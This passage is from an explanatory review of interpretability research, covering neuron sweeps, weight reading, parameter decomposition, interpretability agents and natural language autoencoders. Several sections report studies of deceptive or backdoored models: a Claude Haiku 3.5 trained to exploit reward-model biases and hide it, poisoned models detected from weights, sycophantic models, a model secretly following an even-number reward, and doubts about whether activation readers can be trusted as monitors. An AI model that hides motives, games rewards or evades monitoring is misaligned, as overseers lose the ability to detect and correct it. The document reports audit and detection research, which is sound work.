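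Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If that holds generally, an integrating tool could compare neurons from different layers without translating between them.

Facts were less tidy, because researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got one wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread out but still readable. This is encouraging for a scan, but it means that a fact has to be explained by a group of neurons. Arora and colleagues had already developed a method for tracing such groups. It estimates each neuron's influence using gradients, which measure how much a small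 change in each activation would alter the output.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether single neurons are useful for safety. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything. These neurons detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods.

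An auditor could also compare each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, and so find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in the new version. The same approach suggested that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge hid it rather than removed it. This comparison lets an auditor concentrate on the neurons that changed, but it can't be used on a model trained from scratch, which has no original to compare with.

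### Pushing every neuron

Another way to study every neuron is to change its activation and read the model's output. In one large sweep, researchers raised and then lowered the activation of each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons, one neuron at a time. After each change, they prompted the model with "Who are you?" They sorted the 884,736 replies into categories and published them in a searchable library. The neuron count equals 36 layers of 12,288, which matches Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-32B.

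In 34,220 replies, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. The rest were normal, incoherent, or from an assistant that had changed in some way but was still recognisably an AI. Some replies were hateful, violent or sexual, or concerned self-harm. The researchers used the same method on other models, including talkie, which normally answers as a person of its time, so anyone can compare how easily each model loses its usual identity.

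The sweep covers every neuron in both directions, and it shows how each one affects behaviour, whereas a list of activating texts shows only a correlation. It can find single neurons that change how a model describes itself. Someone studying how training keeps a model in the role of an assistant could start with those neurons and trace their connections.

Artificially changing a neuron's activation can't show that the neuron stores the persona that then appears. The change may take the activation far outside its normal range, and the model may respond by producing some character from its training data. A neuron that promotes words about the sea could cause output such as "I am a sailor" without having anything to do with identity. To check, researchers would have to see whether the persona also appears when ordinary texts activate the neuron.

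A normal reply doesn't show that a neuron is harmless. A neuron that inserts a security flaw into computer code would probably have no effect on the answer to "Who are you?" Researchers could repeat the sweep with requests for code, but they would need to guess which requests would reveal the flaw, and a neuron that depends on a rare phrase might do nothing without it.

The sweep would also miss a persona that appears only when two neurons are active together. Testing every pair in both directions would take about 391 billion replies for each question.

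## Reading the weights themselves

Probes, dictionaries, neuron labels and sweeps all require running the network, so they show only what it did on the inputs somebody tried. The weights and the architecture together fully specify what a network does on every possible input, so Atkinson (2024) asks in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* why researchers don't simply train a program to turn weights into explanations.

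Suppose a neuron has 30 inputs, each 0 or 1, with a weight of 1 on each input and a bias of −29. It activates only when all 30 inputs are 1, which is one combination in about a billion. A researcher who recorded its activation on a million random combinations would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of seeing it activate, but could work out the trigger at once by reading the weights. The student who solved the Jane Street puzzle similarly read the stored fingerprint in the biases before finding any text that matched it.

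The neuron is easy to read because we know what its inputs are. In the middle of a real network, its inputs would be the outputs of other neurons, and the researcher would have to find out what each one detects and whether any text can activate all 30 together.

### What a single weight means

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, were surprised by how rarely researchers looked at weights beyond a network's first layer. They discuss three obstacles to doing so: context, indirect connections and scale.

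We can't interpret a weight until we understand the neurons at both ends. If the weight from neuron A to neuron B is 0.8, all we know is that A pushes B up. If A detects wheels and B detects cars, the weight means that wheels count as evidence of a car. If B detects boats instead, we have probably mislabeled one of the neurons. We also can't learn much from the size of a weight alone. In a network that uses ReLU, we could double A's bias and all its incoming weights and halve all its outgoing ones. This would change the 0.8 to 0.4 without changing what the network computes.

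Two neurons can also be connected through others. Researchers can estimate the combined effect by multiplying the weights along each route and adding the results, but this ignores the activation functions. Suppose a signal *s* reaches neuron B with a weight of 1 and neuron C with a weight of −1, and both feed neuron D with a weight of 1. The estimate is (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0, as if *s* had no effect on D. With ReLU, B passes on *s* when it is positive and C passes on −*s* when it is negative, so D receives the absolute value of *s*. Voss and colleagues describe a case like this in InceptionV1, where some neurons detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture whichever side the fine texture is on. Their estimated connections to neurons two layers back cancel out, although those neurons strongly influence them.

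There are also too many weights to examine one by one. A neuron in Qwen3-32B has 5,120 in each of its three sets, and researchers usually look at the largest and ignore the rest. Suppose ten weights in a set are 1, the other 5,110 are 0.02 or −0.02, and every input is 1. The large weights add up to 10. The small ones typically add up to about 1.4 in either direction if their signs are random, but to about 102 if they are all positive. Voss and colleagues did not know how much small weights matter, but thought polysemantic neurons might be a sign that these weights matter a lot.

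Researchers have had some success splitting groups of weights into a few shared patterns. For example, six neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse texture combine just two patterns, one for each texture. But these patterns no longer line up with the neurons' activation functions, and each group of neurons has its own set, which makes it hard to build up a picture of the whole network.

### Splitting a network into components

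Parameter decomposition tries to split all of a network's weights in a consistent way into components that add up to the original weights. The network should need only a few of these components for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) introduced the first version, in which each component was as large as the network itself. A thousand components for Qwen3-32B would have taken up 65 terabytes.

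Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the components much smaller. They write each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple matrices:

*W* ≈ *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + *U*ₙ*V*ₙᵀ.

Each *V* is a direction the component reads from its input, and each *U* is a direction it writes to its output. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition. In the network that stores five features in two numbers, *W* has five columns, one for each feature's direction. A natural component would contain one of these columns and zeros everywhere else. When only feature 1 is present, the network needs only the first component.

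To find such components, the method repeats these steps over many inputs:

1. A small trained function estimates how important each component is for the current input. The estimate, *g*, runs from 0 (the network can do without it) to 1 (the network needs all of it).
2. The program draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1 for each component and multiplies the component by *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*. A component with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between full strength and nothing.
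3. The program runs the network with the altered weights and measures how far its output is from the original output.
4. Training adjusts the components and the importance estimates to reduce the total loss.

The loss is

*L* = *L*(weights) + β₁*L*(output) + β₂*L*(output, one layer at a time) + β₃Σ*g*ᵖ.

The first term is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The second is the output error from step 3, and the third is the same error when the program alters only one layer. The last term penalises importance, because the method could otherwise treat every component as essential. The βs set how much each term counts, and *p* is a positive number that researchers choose.

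The program multiplies the components marked unimportant by random numbers, rather than removing them all at once, because removal can miss components that cancel each other out. Suppose that two components add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so a removal test could call both unimportant. If the program instead multiplies them by 0.2 and 0.9, they add 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, and the output changes. To prevent that change, the method has to mark both components as important.

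### What the method has recovered

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on small networks for which they believed they knew the correct components. For a network with five features in two dimensions, they allowed the method 20 components. Five matched the five columns of *W* almost perfectly in direction and length, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The method also worked with 40 features in ten dimensions. The older version of the method made the components about 10% too short, much like the shrinkage in sparse autoencoders.

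A harder test used a network that calculates *x* + ReLU(*x*) for 100 inputs but has only 50 neurons. The network spreads each calculation over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several calculations, so reading it one neuron at a time would be misleading. The method split the incoming weights into 100 components, one for each calculation. It also worked when the researchers spread the neurons over two or three layers. But when the penalty for importance was too low, one input used many components, and when it was too high, the method split the outgoing weights into too many pieces.

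Nobody knows the correct components of a language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version of the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The program scales the unimportant components at random and also searches for the combination of scalings that does the most damage. It split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were in use. The model needed an average of 205 components for each token.

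| Components used | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The components therefore add up to nearly the original model, but the ones the method labels important perform only as well as the model did after 12% of its training. The harmful search exposed larger errors, even though it could alter only what was supposed to be unimportant. The output was still partly sensible after 20 steps, but by 160 it no longer resembled the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, but this one fails quite early.

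The method did well on attention, which had been difficult for transcoders. Many components span several attention heads, so a reader that labelled one head at a time would see only fragments of what they do. The researchers also used the components to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts words for emotions. When they built attribution graphs from the components, the harmful search seemed important for finding the right ones. In a forum post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they say this casts some doubt on circuits that others have found with weaker tests.

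Components can have some of the same problems as neurons. A few seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the activation they read was positive and the other when it was negative, as a neuron can. In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expected the method to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model uses all of them on every token.

This approach also depends on which inputs the researchers use, which weakens the claim that it covers all of them. The components include every weight, once the researchers add a remainder for whatever the sum misses, but the method learns which weights belong together by running the network on ordinary text. Bushnaq and colleagues count a component as in use if its average importance is above one in a million. A component that was essential on one token in two million and unimportant on the rest would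 fall below that threshold and join the roughly 29,000 that they consider unused. Someone could still inspect its weights, but nothing would draw attention to them.

The 67-million-weight model appears to be the largest language model that anyone had decomposed in this way by late 2026. Qwen3-32B has about 490 times as many weights. In May, the researchers considered the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, according to LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast that reads out forum posts. A later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, still used the 67-million-weight model. In that project, retraining just one component, whose label mentioned only German, gave better results than retraining a wider selection.

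### Training a network to be readable

Another approach is to train a new network whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with the vast majority of their weights held at zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, so researchers have far fewer connections to follow.

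Gao and colleagues took several simple tasks and, for each one, removed parts of the sparse model until they had the smallest circuit that still reached a given level of performance. They did the same with an ordinary, dense model that predicted text about as well overall. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections on average. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections. When they instead ablated only the circuit, performance dropped severely. The circuits are therefore both sufficient and necessary for their tasks.

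This is much harder in an ordinary model, as a well-known circuit from 2022 shows. Researchers at Redwood Research studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They traced the answer to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a final group copies the remaining name into the prediction. The circuit also includes negative heads, which make the right answer less likely, and backup heads, which take over the copying when the usual heads are disabled, an effect called self-repair.

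The 26 heads in the 2022 circuit contain about 5.1 million of GPT-2 small's weights, or about 197,000 each. The account explains what each group of heads does, but not what most of those weights are for. OpenAI's circuits are much more detailed because they consist of individual connections. But they explain simple behaviours in models built to be readable, whereas GPT-2 small wasn't designed with that in mind.

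*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not the case in dense models. The paper also counts the zeros as explained, since they do nothing, and this can make coverage look better than it is. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and half of the others have an explanation, 99.5% of all weights are explained, but only half of the ones that affect the output are.

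Holding most of a network's weights at zero makes it easier to read but less capable. Such a network can't fit its training data better than the best unrestricted network of the same size, so a developer would need a larger one to get the same performance. Ordinary chips would also spend much of their time multiplying by zero. Companies are therefore unlikely to build their most capable models this way.

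A readable new model also doesn't explain an existing one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They trained the pair to still predict text when a calculation switches between sparse and dense layers. An explanation of the sparse model could then help explain the dense one, but only to the extent that the translation is accurate and the two models compute in the same way.

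### Language models that read weights as text

Weights are numbers, so a language model can read them as text. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post in which GPT-6 Astra did this with small networks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Astra was given only the weights of four networks that play simple video games and named all four games. It also recognised which shape each of three image generators draws. It could tell which of two versions of a small language model had been trained to flatter users only after the researchers also gave it attention patterns.

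In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the game test three times with both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Both named the right game every time, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. Most of the information came from the first layer, where the weights show which board squares matter for each kind of object, and a person can see much the same thing in a heatmap. When the researchers trained networks on three games they had invented, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

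The most complete reading was of a network that Astra had written itself. Takehi and colleagues had found that Astra could write the weights of a game-playing network without training it. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to translate Astra's network for the game Breakout into ordinary code. The two models could analyse the weights with a program but could not run the network. Both produced code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. They found that the network predicts where the ball will land, moves the paddle there and ignores the bricks.

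Supporters of a whole-network scan hope for results like this, but this network was unusually easy to read. Its neurons worked like on/off switches, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas a trained network of the same design uses nearly all of its weights. Astra had in effect translated a short program into weights, and the two models translated it back.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on trained image classifiers. Claude received each network's weights, about 125,000 of them, as text and had no tools or way to run the network.

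| What the network was trained on | Its accuracy | Claude's answer | Claude's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a standard set of vehicle and animal photos | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90–92% |
| Japanese characters | 98% | Handwritten digits | 80–85% |
| Cats and dogs | 88% | Wrong once, right once | 30–35% |
| Fast food | 53–58% | CIFAR-10 | 45–60% |
| Satellite photos | 99.6% | Animal photos | 70% |

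Claude was good at calculations that involved only a few numbers. For one network, it worked out that training had stopped after about three steps. It inferred this from values near 0.73 in a running average that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Claude was much worse at saying what the numbers meant. In the satellite network, it correctly linked a feature for dark green to the fourth output, counting from zero, but decided that this output meant "frog" when it meant trees.

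Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs in a CIFAR-10 network without changing what it computes. Claude still correctly found that the outputs fell into two groups, but it named them from memory, using the standard order, so all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. Claude also reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. Most of these tests were single runs, and Ahmed accepts that no reader may be able to follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. The tests therefore don't show what a model with better tools could do.

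Kundu found a similar reliance on familiar answers. When Claude tried to identify the language of small language models, it said "English" in all 15 attempts, although the models had been trained on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English. But when it looked for the attention head that copies earlier text, its answer included the correct head every time. It also picked out the flattering model in all six attempts, which Astra had failed to do. Claude had the model's vocabulary for that test, and Kundu's networks were different from the MIT group's, so the results do not show whether Claude or Astra is better at reading weights.

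A successful repair does not prove that a model understood the weights, either. Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by removing an internal direction that made it repeat itself. Claude raised the same model's score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% by changing only its final output stage. Both were allowed to run the model on practice problems. Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that the abilities probably emerged only because Astra's training included earlier experiments by people.

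Goworek and colleagues also tried an audit. In 10 of 10 runs, Astra picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, using only the weights and without running any code. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs when the poisoning came from extra training afterwards, and it identified a malicious add-on in 23 of 32 cases. This could be useful as a warning, especially since it doesn't require guessing which input would reveal the problem. But Astra never found the trigger or described what the poisoned model would do.

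Size is a problem even for networks far smaller than a modern language model. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457. Kundu's most compact format with three decimal places takes 2.63 tokens per weight, so all of Qwen3-32B would take 86 billion tokens. At the $4 per million tokens that Kundu paid, reading them once would cost about $345,000. A large company could easily afford this, but each million-token portion would hold only about 25 of the model's 1.64 million neurons, and nearly every weight in it would connect to neurons in other portions.

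## Tools that combine the readings

A language model that reads a network 25 neurons at a time produces many partial readings. The proposal's fourth premise is that another tool can combine them into an account of the whole network. The supervisory network in the forum post was an early design for such a tool. Researchers have since built two kinds: AI agents that run experiments on a network, and models that translate activations into ordinary language.

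### Five correct labels and one missing sign

Suppose that a small part of a chatbot decides whether to add a warning to an answer. Three neurons detect whether the user's text mentions a medicine, mentions a child, and says that the user is a doctor. Each has an activation of 1 if so and 0 if not. Two more neurons combine them:

child's medicine = ReLU(medicine + child − 1)

doctor's question = ReLU(medicine + child + doctor − 2)

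The chatbot adds a warning if "child's medicine" − 2 × "doctor's question" is positive.

| The text mentions | Child's medicine | Doctor's question | Total | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medicine | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A medicine and a child | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A medicine and a child, and the user is a doctor | 1 | 1 | −1 | No |

An automated reader could label all five neurons correctly from the texts that activate them. Those labels would still be correct if the −2 were +2, but doctors would then get the highest total instead of no warning.

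Even here, an integrating tool has to choose what to measure, since ablating the doctor neuron changes nothing unless the text also mentions a medicine and a child. It may have to reconcile two readings of the last neuron, "a doctor asks about a child's medicine" and "prevents warnings", which sound different but are both right. It should group the neurons into a rule and an exception, and predict what the network will do on new texts. It should also report what it hasn't established, such as whether a nurse counts as a doctor.

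A conclusion about a real network may depend on far more labels. If each label has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is about 82% for twenty labels and 37% for a hundred. For a 95% chance that all twenty are correct, each would need to be 99.7% accurate. The largest Gemma 3 model needs roughly 290,000 neurons per token, so even with 99% accuracy, about 2,900 of the labels behind each prediction would be wrong.

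Many of those errors would be harmless, because several neurons often carry the same signal. The errors also probably aren't independent. If one language model writes all the labels, its mistakes will tend to cluster, so a set of twenty labels is more likely to be entirely right, but the mistakes are harder to notice.

### Agents that run experiments

An agent can look for the missing sign by testing the network. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that people had already explained. The agent studied one component at a time. It looked at which words an attention head attended to and which predictions the head made more likely, wrote three to five hypotheses, and chose the next experiments, such as replacing the head's output with its output on a different prompt. It requested about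 14 experiments per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, a job that researchers still mostly do by hand for the features in attribution graphs.

The agent's explanations came fairly close to the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of measurements and answered in a single step. The comparison was also a poor test. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, it listed the heads and their functions from memory. Some of the published labels were also doubtful. One head was labeled as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts.

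Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a check that doesn't need human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by the effects of such swaps, with higher scores when heads were more interchangeable within groups than between them. Across five circuits, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent had found some real structure, but by this measure even the experts' groups contained heads that were only slightly more interchangeable with each other than with heads in other groups. The measure may be too strict, since a head moved to another layer receives inputs it was not trained on.

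In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. This gave them correct answers that no language model was likely to have memorised. One transformer computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "c, x, a", it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP marks each x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

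The agent received five input-output examples and a list of the circuit's components, but no description of the task. For each component, it made observations, proposed a hypothesis and tested it by intervention, with up to three attempts. It then gave the component one of five role tags and described its job. It also worked out the overall task.

| Model running the agent | Role tags correct | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code that ran without error |
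|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

An agent that always chose the most common tag would have been right 44% of the time. In a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses of the three strongest models almost always followed from their observations, and most of the problems arose when the models tested them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were more likely to check only part of the hypothesis. Newer models write better code, so some of these errors may already be rare.

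An agent can also identify the task without understanding the circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified the task as often as their own agent did (77%). But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four cases it never loaded the network, because it could guess the task from the examples.

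The researchers also tried their agent on an ordinary language model, Llama 3 8B, using a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers. People judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini had written the best descriptions for the small circuits, but here it often described components as helping to produce the answer when their activity only matched it.

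### Agents that choose their own hypotheses

The agents in these two tests received a circuit that somebody had already found, but in *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents only a topic. One agent proposes hypotheses, drawing on a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work. Another tests them with a library of 32 methods. A third checks whether the conclusions hold with other methods, data or models, and a fourth decides what to revise. When the researchers asked the system to reproduce 16 published papers, it ran the experiments more reliably than Claude Code or an earlier AI-scientist system.

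In one study, the system investigated how models distinguish facts from people's beliefs. A prompt might contain the statement that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey, followed by a question about either where the final is or where James believes it is. In the small model Pythia-1B, the system found one attention head that mattered for questions about James's belief and three for questions about the facts.

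| Heads removed | Correct about the facts | Correct about the stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 86% |
| The one "belief" head | 71% | 34% |
| The three "fact" heads | 21% | 100% |

The last row suggests that without the three heads, the model mostly repeats what James believes, whichever question it is asked. Removing the "belief" head barely affected the model's predictions on general text. This comes much closer to explaining a computation than a list of labels does, because it lets us predict the effect of each removal. But it covers only four heads and one type of question, and a person chose the topic. Scanning a whole network would require finding the important questions as well as answering them.

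Some researchers also want to use such agents to repair models. In January 2026, Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposed a system that would let a doctor question a medical AI and correct it in ordinary language. If a neuron activates for "patient age 72", it might detect age, medical risk or any number above 50. To distinguish age from risk, the agent would test the neuron on a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few. This matters because removing a risk detector to correct an age bias would also remove sound medical judgement.

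Barez hasn't built the system yet. He proposes to treat the result of an intervention as the ground truth, so a repair that works would show that the explanation behind it was right. That goes a little too far, since steering corrected most of the website model's made-up actions even though the direction didn't simply represent making things up.

### Translating activations into words

Barez's agent would use an "investigator", a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Pan and colleagues and Costarelli and colleagues both trained such models in 2024. Costarelli's group called theirs meta-models and showed that they could read a different model's activations. Both groups trained their models on fairly narrow tasks. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a model they call an oracle on about a million examples of several kinds.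 They insert activations from the target model into the oracle's early layers, next to a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" In training, the oracle answered questions about instructions given to the target, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after the activations.

The researchers then tried the oracles on models that others had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time when asked a single question, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Its training had included no activations from models with secrets. But it often guessed wrong, and it answered even when it had little evidence, because nobody had trained it to express doubt.

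These readers are also hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from the text, as anyone who had it could. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word is not in the text.

A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking for a description without asking about anything in particular. They use two copies of the target model, the verbaliser and the reconstructor. Both first practise on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. Training then repeats these steps:

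1. The target model reads some text, and the program takes an activation vector *h* from one layer.
2. The verbaliser receives *h*, but not the text, and writes several descriptions of it.
3. The reconstructor reads each description *z* and produces its own estimate of the activation, *ĥ*(*z*).
4. The program rewards the verbaliser for descriptions with a low error ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖², and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error further.

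The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have helped Anthropic diagnose faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. This led the researchers to training examples that paired a question translated into English with an untranslated Russian answer.

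Reading everything this way would be expensive, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. For a trillion tokens of text, describing the activations of one layer of Qwen3-32B would cost at least 500 times as much as running the model, or $45 million. Describing all 64 layers would cost nearly $3 billion. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the cost by describing the average activation over a stretch of text. This worked well for information present throughout the stretch, such as signs that the model was making something up, but badly for a secret word that showed mainly at one position.

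### A hidden motive

The most realistic test so far used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it found the single motive behind the odd behaviour.

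According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with these descriptions but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned known biases of reward models.

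This is an advance, but someone who runs such an audit still has to recognise the right answer. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success and attempts are independent, at least one of twenty attempts will succeed about 92% of the time. On average, 17 or 18 of the twenty reports will give a wrong answer or none. If the wrong answers all differ, the right one might stand out by appearing more than once.

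The researchers also used earlier work to choose which layer to read. That work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, so they read a layer there. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through referred to some of the individual biases but not to the idea that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

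### Naming a cause

To combine readings, a tool has to explain how one thing leads to another. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders help with this. They started from unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B explained a program that contained this function:

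`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min`

The model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers, but the formula gives 2 to 11. When an agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so it had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

The researchers collected many such experiments, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. Sometimes it had only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use one of the three tools on the target model. None of the tools improved its predictions for either target model. They didn't improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

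The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated that the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. The chatbot example had the same gap, since every neuron had a correct label but the reader still didn't know whether the last neuron caused warnings or prevented them.

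This is the most direct evidence available on premise 4, and it is discouraging, but it doesn't cover every kind of tool. All three tools read activations, and the researchers did not allow interventions because those could have revealed the answer directly. Circuits or weights might contain the missing connections. The forum post *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a version of the autoencoder that describes how several layers change an activation, instead of describing the activation itself.

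Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also re-examined the faults that the autoencoders had helped to explain, including the Russian answers, and found that a Claude Opus model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The autoencoders' descriptions may still have saved time by pointing to the right guess early. Such descriptions can also contain information that is hard to get otherwise. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period, it was usually more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text.

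### Checking the reader

The agents, oracles and verbalisers are themselves neural networks that nobody has fully read. If we scanned them with another tool of the same kind, we would have the same question about what that tool computes.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstructing an activation from its description shows only that the description identifies the activation. A book's shelf number also identifies the book without describing its contents. In the same way, a description could produce a good copy of the activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, so reconstruction may not be the independent check it appears to be.

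*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this with one publicly released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to measure which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The activation's own description scored better than one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim added or substituted, the original scored better only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that could be chance. These were also the easy cases, because anyone could check the claims against the conversation. Claims about the model's own reasoning are much harder to check.

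Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful, either. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their test scores rose early in training, but some later fell while reconstruction kept improving. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having a language model reward true ones near the end of training, but doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

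The two halves of an autoencoder could also develop a private code whose meaning a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The best reply to the problem is to test predictions from the reader's claims on the target network, so that nobody has to trust the reader. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and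 added the difference to the model at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer to give, so it hadn't simply made a particular word more likely.

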